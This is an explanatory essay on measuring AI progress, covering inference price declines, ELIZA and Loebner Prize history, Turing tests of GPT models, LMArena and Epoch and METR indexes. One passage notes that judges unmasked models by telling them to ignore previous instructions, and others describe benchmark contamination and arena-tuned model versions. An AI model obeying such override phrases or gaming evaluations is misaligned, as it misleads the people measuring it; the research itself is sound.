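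Zhu's index fell in steps. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and there was no clear decline from January to July 2026. Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. Hardware costs fall for old and new models alike, so if sellers passed on the savings, the prices of old models should fall too. Zhu tracked each model's own price and found a decline of only 7% a year.

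*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Prices adjusted for capability and other features fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold annually, between February 2024 and October 2026. This is faster than Zhu's estimate, but Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to heavily used models and included 2024. The average price that buyers paid per token fell only 17% a year because they used most of the savings to move to better models.

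Falling prices can also be a sign of weaker demand. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that token prices had fallen sharply over the previous few months, raising questions about the strength of the AI boom. A price cut to attract customers would look like technical progress in any series that records only prices and scores. Published prices also miss the discounts that large customers often negotiate privately.

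### Test scores and short records

The cheapest model to reach a given score may be better at the test than at the skill it is meant to measure. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, or choose training data that resembles them. Searching for the cheapest model makes this problem worse, because a single small model with an inflated score can set a new low price.

Zhu could check nine of the tests that link older models to newer ones, and six showed signs that models may have seen the questions during training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in price dropped from 53% to 30%. Researchers can therefore agree on which model is better and still disagree widely about how fast the price of a given level of skill is falling.

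Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that real work also includes retries, automatic checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of completed work to fall much more slowly than the price of a correct test answer. If a task needs $1 of computing and $20 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing cuts the task's total cost by less than 5%.

The fastest rates are especially unreliable because they come from short records. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) reported yearly price falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. In Epoch AI's data for that study, the cheapest model to match GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and by December another cost $0.12. That is about a 60-fold fall in seven months, or roughly 1,200-fold if it continued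 for a full year. A line fitted through those two prices and the two record lows between them gives a yearly fall of about 900-fold. The study left out reasoning models, whose long answers make prices per token misleading.

Gundlach and colleagues got lower rates partly because they counted tokens and began in April 2024, after some of the earliest price cuts. Their nineteen months of data are too short to show how the price of one skill changes over decades. Chess gives a rough idea of the long-run change. In hippke's tests, better programs cut the computing needed for a given level of play about 800-fold over some 25 years, while the computers became about 200 times as fast. If a home computer cost about the same throughout, the price of that level fell about 160,000-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, the same fall would take less than five years.

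## Conversation programs as benchmarks, from ELIZA to language models

Price records for language models cover only a few years, but conversation programs date back to the 1960s. The best-known early one, ELIZA, still runs, so researchers can have the same judges evaluate both ELIZA and a recent language model.

The usual test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed an "imitation game" in 1950. In the standard version, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell the two apart. Turing meant it as a test of intelligence, but it can also measure the narrow skill of passing for a person in a short typed conversation.

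### How ELIZA works

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA for an IBM 7094 mainframe that people used through a typewriter. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in detail how the program worked because he wanted readers to stop being dazzled by it.

ELIZA follows a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks into questions. The program scans each message from left to right for keywords and, if it finds several, uses the highest-ranked one. It cuts the message at commas and periods, so it works on only a single phrase.

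Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a phrase into parts. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "It seems that you hate me". The keyword is "you", and one of its rules is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. The phrase fits this template, so ELIZA cuts it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply:

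(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third part, so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA has no information about hatred and would handle "admire" the same way. If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the template would not have matched because the input has no "me", and ELIZA would have tried other rules. The last rule for "you" matches any phrase that contains the word.

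When a message has no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that a boyfriend insisted on the visit. Near the end, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program produced this perceptive-sounding question just by storing the earlier phrase and reusing it.

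Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users credited ELIZA with background knowledge in the same way, and researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA's replies depend only on its script and the conversation, so a computer a million times as fast would print the same replies sooner. In a swap experiment, moving the old program to a new machine would add nothing to its skill, because improving ELIZA requires writing more rules.

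### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. PARRY tracked three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. It searched each message for word patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. PARRY then picked a ready-made sentence from a list that suited those levels, such as hostile replies when anger was high.

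For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists each interview one real patient and PARRY by teletype. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. The researchers then tried 100 members of a computing society, thinking that people who knew computers would do better. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

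(History of Information gives 48% as the psychiatrists' score, but in the 1972 report they scored 51%.)

Both results are close to chance, though the samples were small. With 41 judges, the true rate of correct answers could have been anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The design also helped PARRY, because the interviewers didn't know that one of their patients was a program and had no reason to ask questions that would expose it. Having judges read transcripts instead of asking questions themselves may make little difference, since Rathi, Bergen and Jones found that people who read old Turing test transcripts perform about as well as those who ask the questions. But the interrogators in those transcripts were trying to find the machine.

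Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing. Simulating a patient with paranoia also helped PARRY, because people expect evasive or irrelevant answers from such a patient. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, recounts Weizenbaum's parody of the experiment. Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism that responded to nothing, and pointed out that it could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

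### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, paid for an annual Turing test contest and promised $100,000 for the first program to pass in full. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, served as a referee.

The organizers knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they made the test easier. Each program and each hidden human had one topic, and the judges had to stay on it. The judges also had to talk as they would to a stranger, without "trickery or guile". The organizers recruited ten judges from the public through a newspaper advertisement and screened out anyone with expertise in computer science.

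Each judge ranked the participants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for computers and those they took for people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500. Equipment failures reduced the number of hidden humans from four to two, and the organizers shortened each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven to meet press deadlines.

On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. But five of the ten judges thought the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, was human. Colby's program, which discussed troubled relationships, fooled two judges, and a program simulating a seven-year-old fooled one. In all, the programs passed for human in 8 of 60 verdicts, or 13%. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans, for a computer as she answered questions about Shakespeare, at least one of them because she knew too much.

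Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", so when his program repeated a judge's words or changed the subject for no reason, the reply could pass as whimsy. Shieber named this strategy "PARRY's finesse", because PARRY's paranoia excused the same faults. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. At a press conference, Weintraub said he would have exposed his own program by typing gibberish and seeing whether the program repeated it later. The rules prohibited that as trickery.

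#### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

Shieber objected that limiting the topic doesn't make conversation a simpler task. The referees had argued over which questions about Washington, DC, counted as natural, and whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was still about Washington. Shieber preferred tests with a limited task, such as transcribing a spoken request to transfer money, because researchers can score the result without asking anyone how human it seems.

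Shieber also thought the prize had come too early. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight that began in 1492. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, nobody has time to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years the organizers announce that flight has made little progress, although science has been advancing throughout in ways that a jumping contest could not measure. When Weintraub won again in 1992 with a similar program, under the topic "men vs. women", Shieber likened the result to a win for bigger springs.

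Loebner replied in *why a loebner prize* that a guaranteed annual prize gave entrants time for long-term work, because there would always be another contest. He expected the contests to measure the state of the art as it advanced. Primitive early winners didn't worry him, since their faults would encourage others to enter. He also argued that even research on springs might have produced something useful, such as a more comfortable coach for Mozart.

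The organizers later dropped the topic limit, which Loebner (2003) called a "horrible rule". According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong views on Bill Clinton, and the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* mentions an article by Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". Hutchens argued that the test rewards only the ability to fool people, which Weizenbaum had shown to be easy. The contest ended around 2020 without anyone winning the $100,000 prize.

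#### Eugene Goostman

The most publicized claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from a different contest, which the University of Reading organized at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Ten of thirty judges took the program Eugene Goostman for a human after five-minute conversations, and the organizers announced that it had passed. They relied on Turing's statement that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing was making a prediction about future machines, not setting a criterion for passing.

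Goostman was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and poor English. Critics objected to this persona as well as the threshold. Weintraub's program had already met the organizers' standard in 1991, when it fooled half of its judges, although under easier rules. Thirty judges is also too few for a firm conclusion. In recent tests ELIZA has passed for human about 22% of the time, and a program with that rate would fool at least ten of thirty judges in about one in ten such tests.

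### Did conversation fail to follow hardware?

After the 1991 contest, its director, Robert Epstein, concluded that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Over those years, the computing a dollar buys grew about 100,000-fold at the long-run rate, or about 25,000-fold at the rates Nordhaus found for the period. Shieber recognized ELIZA's methods throughout the contest, such as tying replies to trigger words and repeating the judge's sentences with the pronouns switched. Scripted programs were still winning contests more than twenty years later. If the contests measured conversational skill, progress in that skill did not follow the falling price of computing.

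Alternatively, these programs may never have used the cheaper computing. Shieber noted that the 1991 entrants were almost all amateurs, and that professional researchers stayed away because winning would not have advanced their field. The first contest also came at the end of the period when, by Moravec's account, AI programs were limited to about 1 MIPS. That limit lifted during the 1990s, but a scripted program couldn't use a faster machine to give better replies, and its main input was its author's time, which didn't get cheaper.

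I think both readings are right, because they concern different claims. Between 1966 and the 2010s, computing became vastly cheaper but the contest programs barely improved, so conversational skill did not keep pace with the falling cost of computing. The contests don't refute the claim that using more computing improves conversation, because they never tested it. However, anyone can explain away a stalled skill by saying that nobody used enough hardware, so that explanation needs support from programs that did use far more computing and conversed better as a result.

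### Meena, Mitsuku and Cleverbot

Some of that support came from Google. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. They compared it with older chatbots, including Cleverbot and Mitsuku, a largely hand-written program that had won the Loebner Prize five times.

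People had about 100 conversations with each chatbot on any subject they liked. Other workers then labeled every reply as sensible or not, and the sensible ones as specific to the conversation or not. If someone mentions loving tennis, "That's nice" is sensible but not specific. The final score is

SSA = (percentage of sensible replies + percentage of specific replies) / 2

The second label was necessary because judges tend to rate bland replies as sensible. The researchers built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the neural chatbot DialoGPT. But none of its replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

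| | SSA in free conversation |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena with a filter and tuned settings | 79% |
| Meena without them | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |

Unlike in a Turing test, people in this comparison were told that they were talking to a chatbot, so a program gained nothing by pretending to be human. But the conditions weren't identical for every chatbot, because paid workers talked to Meena and Cleverbot, while Google volunteers talked to Mitsuku through its website. The researchers also designed the measure themselves, although they settled on it before testing any chatbot.

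Across versions of Meena, SSA rose as the network got better at predicting the next piece of a real conversation, and prediction explained 93% of the variation in SSA. According to the scaling laws, more training compute improves prediction. The link between compute and SSA is indirect, because better data and network design improve prediction too. Still, more compute could improve conversation by improving prediction, which was not possible with ELIZA.

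A rough calculation shows how far out of reach this method was in 1991. By the usual formula for training compute, a single pass through Meena's data would need at least

6 × 2.6 billion × 40 billion ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations

At 1 MIPS this would take about 20 million years. The gaming card that reaches Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second could do it in about ten weeks. The amateurs who entered the first Loebner contest therefore lacked the computing power to build Meena. They also lacked the network design and the 40 billion words, so cheap hardware was necessary for this advance but not sufficient.

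### ELIZA against GPT

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have used ELIZA as a baseline in a series of Turing tests. They ran the first, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), on a public website. In each game, a volunteer talked to one partner for up to five minutes and then judged whether it was a person or a program. Jones and Bergen analyzed 4,730 games after exclusions.

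In the follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) paid 500 participants, randomly assigned them to groups and had each play one game. About a fifth served as the human partners and the rest as judges.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen switched to a format closer to Turing's. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was human. In the main study, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid workers played just over 1,000 games of up to five minutes. The main study's results first appeared in the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The final version added a study with 205 paid workers and 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes.

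| Study | ELIZA judged human | Language models judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner, volunteers | 22% | GPT-3.5: 20% with its best prompt; GPT-4: 50% with its best prompt | 66% |
| 2024, one partner, paid judges | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2025–26, two partners, 5 minutes | 23% | GPT-4o without persona: 21%; Llama 3.1: 56%; GPT-4.5: 73% | the rest of the verdicts |
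| 2026, two partners, 15 minutes | 17% | Llama 3.1: 56%; GPT-5: 59% | the rest of the verdicts |

If a judge talks to one partner at a time, they can call everyone human or nobody, so the program's score has to be compared with the score real people get. In a test with two partners, the judge has to pick which one is human, and a score of 50% means the program and the person are equally convincing. By that standard, Llama 3.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all passed when given a suitable persona, and judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four.

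#### How ELIZA outscored GPT-3.5

In the 2023 study, ELIZA did surprisingly well, passing for human about as often as GPT-3.5. It passed in 22% of its 171 games, while GPT-3.5 with its best prompt passed in 20% of 79. With so few games, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 10 points in either direction. GPT-3.5 did better in judges' first games, passing in 26% compared with ELIZA's 15%, but those samples were even smaller.

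Jones and Bergen offer several explanations. ELIZA lacked the habits that judges associated with language models, such as giving long and helpful answers. It made so few factual claims that it avoided making false ones. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI system and concluded that they were talking to an uncooperative person. In the later study, one judge who picked ELIZA as the human commented, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

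When the researchers tested GPT-3.5 again in 2024, it scored 50%. They had given it a revised version of the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, which described a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game seriously. OpenAI had also updated the model. ELIZA scored 22% in both studies. If the new judges had been easier to fool, ELIZA's score should have risen too, so most of GPT-3.5's improvement probably came from the prompt or the update.

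#### Persona and compute

Scores depended heavily on the prompt. In 2023 GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt used. In the two-partner test, GPT-4.5 scored 73% with a persona and 36% with only a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human. GPT-4o, which had only the short instruction, did no better than ELIZA, despite requiring an immense amount of training when ELIZA required none.

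Writing a persona for a model takes almost no computing, yet it can affect results more than moving to a newer generation of models. Comparisons across models are therefore weak evidence about the effect of compute unless the prompt stays the same. The 2023 study tested four prompts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Prompt's code name | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | 5% | 17% |
| Juliet | 14% | 24% |
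| November | 20% | 31% |
| Dragon | 14% | 50% |

GPT-4, which outside researchers believe took several times as much computing to train, did better on all four. That fits the compute claim, but some of the results come from only about 20 games, and OpenAI also changed the data and methods. In the controlled study of 2024, the two models scored 54% and 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

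Jones and Bergen think a language model's pass still counts if it needed instructions to adopt a persona. ELIZA's behavior also comes from instructions that a person wrote, and a language model with no instructions would fail at once by identifying itself as an AI. They accept that a model might fail for superficial reasons, but argue that it can't win a direct comparison on tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of its human opponents. Still, the test is a poor measure of how much skill a given amount of training produced, because the wording of the instructions can double a model's score.

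### How good a yardstick is the Turing test?

Judges' expectations of machines change over time. In 1991, a woman's wide knowledge of Shakespeare made her seem like a computer. In the 2026 paper, some of the most accurate verdicts were that someone was human because they lacked knowledge. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the chess and arithmetic that Turing had imagined, while 61% included small talk. Judges did best when they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions. Weintraub had recommended a similar approach in 1991.

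Results depend on who the judges are, even within one year. Llama 3.1 beat its human opponents in 65% of games with paid workers but only 45% with undergraduates, who could ask one another about campus life and the latest slang. A shared culture doesn't always help judges identify the model, though. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers expected Finnish judges to spot a language model in Finnish conversation, but only 17 of 36 final verdicts were correct.

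#### What an unchanged program adds

ELIZA can help correct for differences between judges. I used the Elo formula to convert each program's wins and losses in the five-minute study into a rating lead or deficit against its human opponents.

| | Undergraduates | Paid workers | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 compared with people | +140 | +196 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 compared with people | −32 | +106 | 138 |
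| ELIZA compared with people | −260 | −169 | 90 |
| GPT-4.5 compared with ELIZA | +400 | +365 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 compared with ELIZA | +227 | +275 | 48 |

Llama's rating differs by 138 points between the two groups when measured against people, but by 48 when measured against ELIZA, because ELIZA also did worse with the undergraduates. This correction is only illustrative, since ELIZA played just 60 games with undergraduates and its rating there is uncertain by more than 100 points either way. Using ELIZA as a reliable anchor would require many more games, which cost little apart from the judges' time.

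An anchor also shows whether the judges were paying attention. *Who are you?* describes a test in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% when the partner was a bot. Jones and Bergen pointed out in 2023 that the players may have been careless. The test had no weak program for comparison, so the 60% score can't show whether the bots were good or the players were inattentive.

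Comparisons between studies have the same problem. According to the 2026 paper, judges in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90% of the time, so those models won less than 10% of their games, compared with 23% for ELIZA. ELIZA is unlikely to be better at conversation, so differences in judges, prompts or time limits probably explain its higher score. Researchers could check this if the earlier tests had included the same copy of ELIZA.

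The version of ELIZA used in a test matters, because several different programs have had that name. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains that Bernie Cosell wrote a version in Lisp soon after Weizenbaum's paper, and that this version spread over the early internet while the original was almost forgotten. Jones and Bergen used a modern Python version based on the DOCTOR script. Lane, Hay and colleagues have since restored the original from a printout in Weizenbaum's archives and run it on a simulated IBM 7094, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). They published everything needed to run it, so future tests could use the original 1960s program.

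Language models are less dependable as anchors when only their developer can run them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fifteen-minute study, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5 and couldn't measure how the extra time affected GPT-4.5's score. They could test Llama 3.1 again because Meta had released the model for others to run. Among paid workers, Llama's score fell from 65% to 56% in the longer test, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that more time helps judges somewhat.

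The meaning of ELIZA's score can change even if the program doesn't. People in the 1960s could be impressed that a computer answered at all, while some recent judges pick ELIZA as the human because it behaves so unlike a modern assistant. If language models become even more polished, ELIZA's score could rise. With only one old program, researchers can't distinguish this drift from judges becoming more gullible, which is a reason to keep several anchors with different weaknesses.

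#### A narrow range

The scale leaves little room to distinguish programs at either end. In chess, Rebel lost 1,000 games in a row to a modern program, but judges still pick ELIZA over a real person in about one game in five. A score of 50% means that judges can't tell the program from a person. Above that, the score shows how well a program matches the judges' idea of a person, which Jones and Bergen think is what the test measures in any case. So GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't mean it converses better than people do, and a later model that scored 80% wouldn't necessarily converse better than GPT-4.5.

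The useful range for a comparison with hardware is therefore about 20% to 50%. Scripted programs stayed near the bottom of it for decades, apart from a few higher scores that owed much to lenient rules and clever personas. Language models then crossed the whole range within a few years. This is very different from the steady rise of chess ratings, partly because the conversation test can't measure much progress outside this range.

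### Ratings by user votes

LMArena is a website that researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site combines the votes into ratings on a scale like Elo's, which has no upper limit because each new model can keep beating the last.

Votes also reward different behavior than a Turing test does. A model that pretends to be bad at mathematics may do well in the test, but it will lose votes from people who want help with mathematics. Votes are therefore a better measure of how useful a model is in conversation, but they don't measure whether it has reached a human level, because no people compete.

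Style can mislead voters, who tend to favor long, friendly and neatly formatted answers, much as slang and spelling mistakes help a program in a Turing test. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the version it had released to the public later ranked far lower.

The changing crowd of voters also makes ratings hard to compare across years. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions the same. A model that never changes can serve as a fixed reference, provided it stays in the contest and people keep asking similar questions. But voters now ask harder questions than they did in 2023, and an old model may lose ground because the questions changed, in which case part of the apparent progress would come from that change.

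LMArena's record is also too short to compare with decades of hardware prices. Adding ELIZA would in principle extend it back to the 1960s, but ELIZA can only rephrase the question, so it would lose almost every vote to a current model. A rating based on so few wins would be mostly guesswork, so ELIZA would need opponents closer to its own level, such as Mitsuku or an early neural chatbot.

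## Joining tests into a trend that lasts decades

Most skills are measured only by fixed tests, not by an open-ended rating like LMArena's. A fixed test is saturated once the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Records of the price of computing cover about eighty years, so comparing a skill's progress with that trend requires joining many short-lived tests together.

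Making one test last longer means giving up some precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates systems well near that level and poorly everywhere else. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range, but it has so few questions at each level that the results are noisy.

Researchers can join tests in four main ways. They can rate all systems in one pool of games, use some of the same systems or questions in two tests, fit a statistical model to many tests at once, or express skill in units of human performance.

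### One pool of players

Games remain useful as tests for a long time because the opponents improve too. Chess ratings cover more than sixty years, although no single opponent was a useful test for all of that time. Programs first played people and later played each other. Joining the ratings from these two periods requires programs that competed in both, because otherwise the ratings have no common reference point.

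With enough overlapping players, the gap between the oldest and newest programs is the sum of the gaps between neighbors. A match as one-sided as Rebel's against a modern Stockfish gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Matches against programs of intermediate strength would have produced a mix of wins and losses, giving a usable estimate at each step. Random errors build up slowly along the chain. If each of ten links is uncertain by 15 points and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by 15 × √10, or about 47 points.

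Errors in the same direction build up much faster. Self-play, in which a program plays earlier versions of itself, tends to inflate ratings. The rating gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 was about 1.7 times as large in the developers' tests as on a list that included unrelated programs. Two versions of one program evaluate most positions similarly, so the newer version may keep winning because of a few corrected faults that other opponents would rarely expose. If every comparison in a sixty-year chain had this bias, the trend would be too steep by the same factor.

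A rating list can also drift if its managers hold the average rating constant while weak programs drop out. Unchanged programs then lose points although they play as well as before. Fixing the rating of one unchanged program, instead of the average, prevents this.

### Systems that take two tests

Outside games, the usual link is a system that has taken both the old test and the new one. Coyle and Hampton joined versions of a processor benchmark this way. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

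log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose program X scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one. Its log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so the new test is harder by 3.04. A later program, Y, takes only the new test and scores 80%, a log-odds of 1.39. On the old test's scale that is 1.39 + 3.04 = 4.43, or a score of 98.8%. The old test could not have measured Y precisely, because few of its questions would have been difficult for Y.

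This assumes that a gain in skill raises scores on both tests by the same number of log-odds, and that X was equally suited to both. The second assumption is risky when only one program links the tests. If X happened to be unusually bad at the new test's format, the new test would seem harder than it is, and every later program would seem better than it is.

Contamination, which means that a system saw test questions or close copies of them in training, does the same kind of damage. If X would have scored only 80% on the old test without leaked answers in its training data, the true difference in difficulty is 2.23 instead of 3.04, and the estimate for Y is too high by 0.81. The estimates for all later programs are too high by the same amount, even though neither Y nor any of those programs saw a leaked question. The error adds a step to the trend that careful testing later can't remove.

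Test makers protect their tests mainly by keeping questions secret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) published 112 of its 544 questions and held back the other 432. But testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions, which makes them harder to keep secret.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends this kind of linking to many tests and models. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index built from 41 benchmarks, linked through models that have scores on several of them. Most models have scores on only a few. The original version used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

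The index borrows its formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The formula is much like the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent, except that the slope varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or training compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its capability.

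The formula depends only on differences, so the numbers need a fixed zero and a fixed unit. Epoch AI sets both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between the two models. The practical meaning of a point depends on the benchmark, as in this comparison of two equally difficult benchmarks.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
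| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a series of models would go from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML in one year, and from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, which would leave ARC-AGI little room to measure further progress.

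#### How much of the gain could cheaper chips explain?

Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which makes the pace claim testable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured the slope within three families of Llama models, each trained with one method. After a rough conversion to the current scale, tenfold more training compute adds about 7 to 11 points. With a fixed budget and method, cheaper chips would increase compute by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, adding only 1 to 2 of the 14 points.

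The full growth in training compute, including bigger budgets, would add about 5 to 8 points. Better methods and data, and the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer, would have to account for the rest. The conversion is rough because the index has changed since the paper and the three families give different results, but the error would have to be enormous for chip prices alone to explain the trend.

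#### What one number leaves out

A single scale is accurate only if a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. But in 2025, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on one that involved images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. For measuring a narrow skill, Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering are better than the general one.

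The assumption fails more badly when the scale includes people as well as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human scores and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. A single difficulty rating for such a benchmark can't fit both groups, so the paper gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

The mix of tests also affects the trend. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count about twice as much. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because hardly any model has yet scored well enough on them to establish their difficulty.

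The index is also less reliable for detecting changes of pace than its smooth line suggests. Its makers found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around spring 2024, some months before reasoning models came out. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated records with a constant pace, it falsely detected a change 38% of the time.

The paper's table of notable models starts with GPT-4, from March 2023, so it spans less than three years. Extending the index to the 1990s would require systems scored on both the old tests and today's. A chess program or speech recognizer from that time can't attempt any question in the present collection, so it can't provide scores to link the two.

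### METR's time horizon

METR avoids arbitrary points by using human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI system attempt the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human minutes)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a model a 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which makes b about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts this model's odds of success by about a third.

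The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long the system takes to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

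#### From two seconds to a week

METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds according to a review on emptysqua.re. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, which left 102 unchanged to link the two versions. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because running those models again would have required rebuilding much of the testing software.

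Over the whole series, the horizon doubled every 196 days with either the old or the new task set. But the new set, in which a third of the tasks were new, noticeably changed the recent trend. From 2023 on, the doubling time was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one. With the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

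By spring the revised test was close to saturation as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

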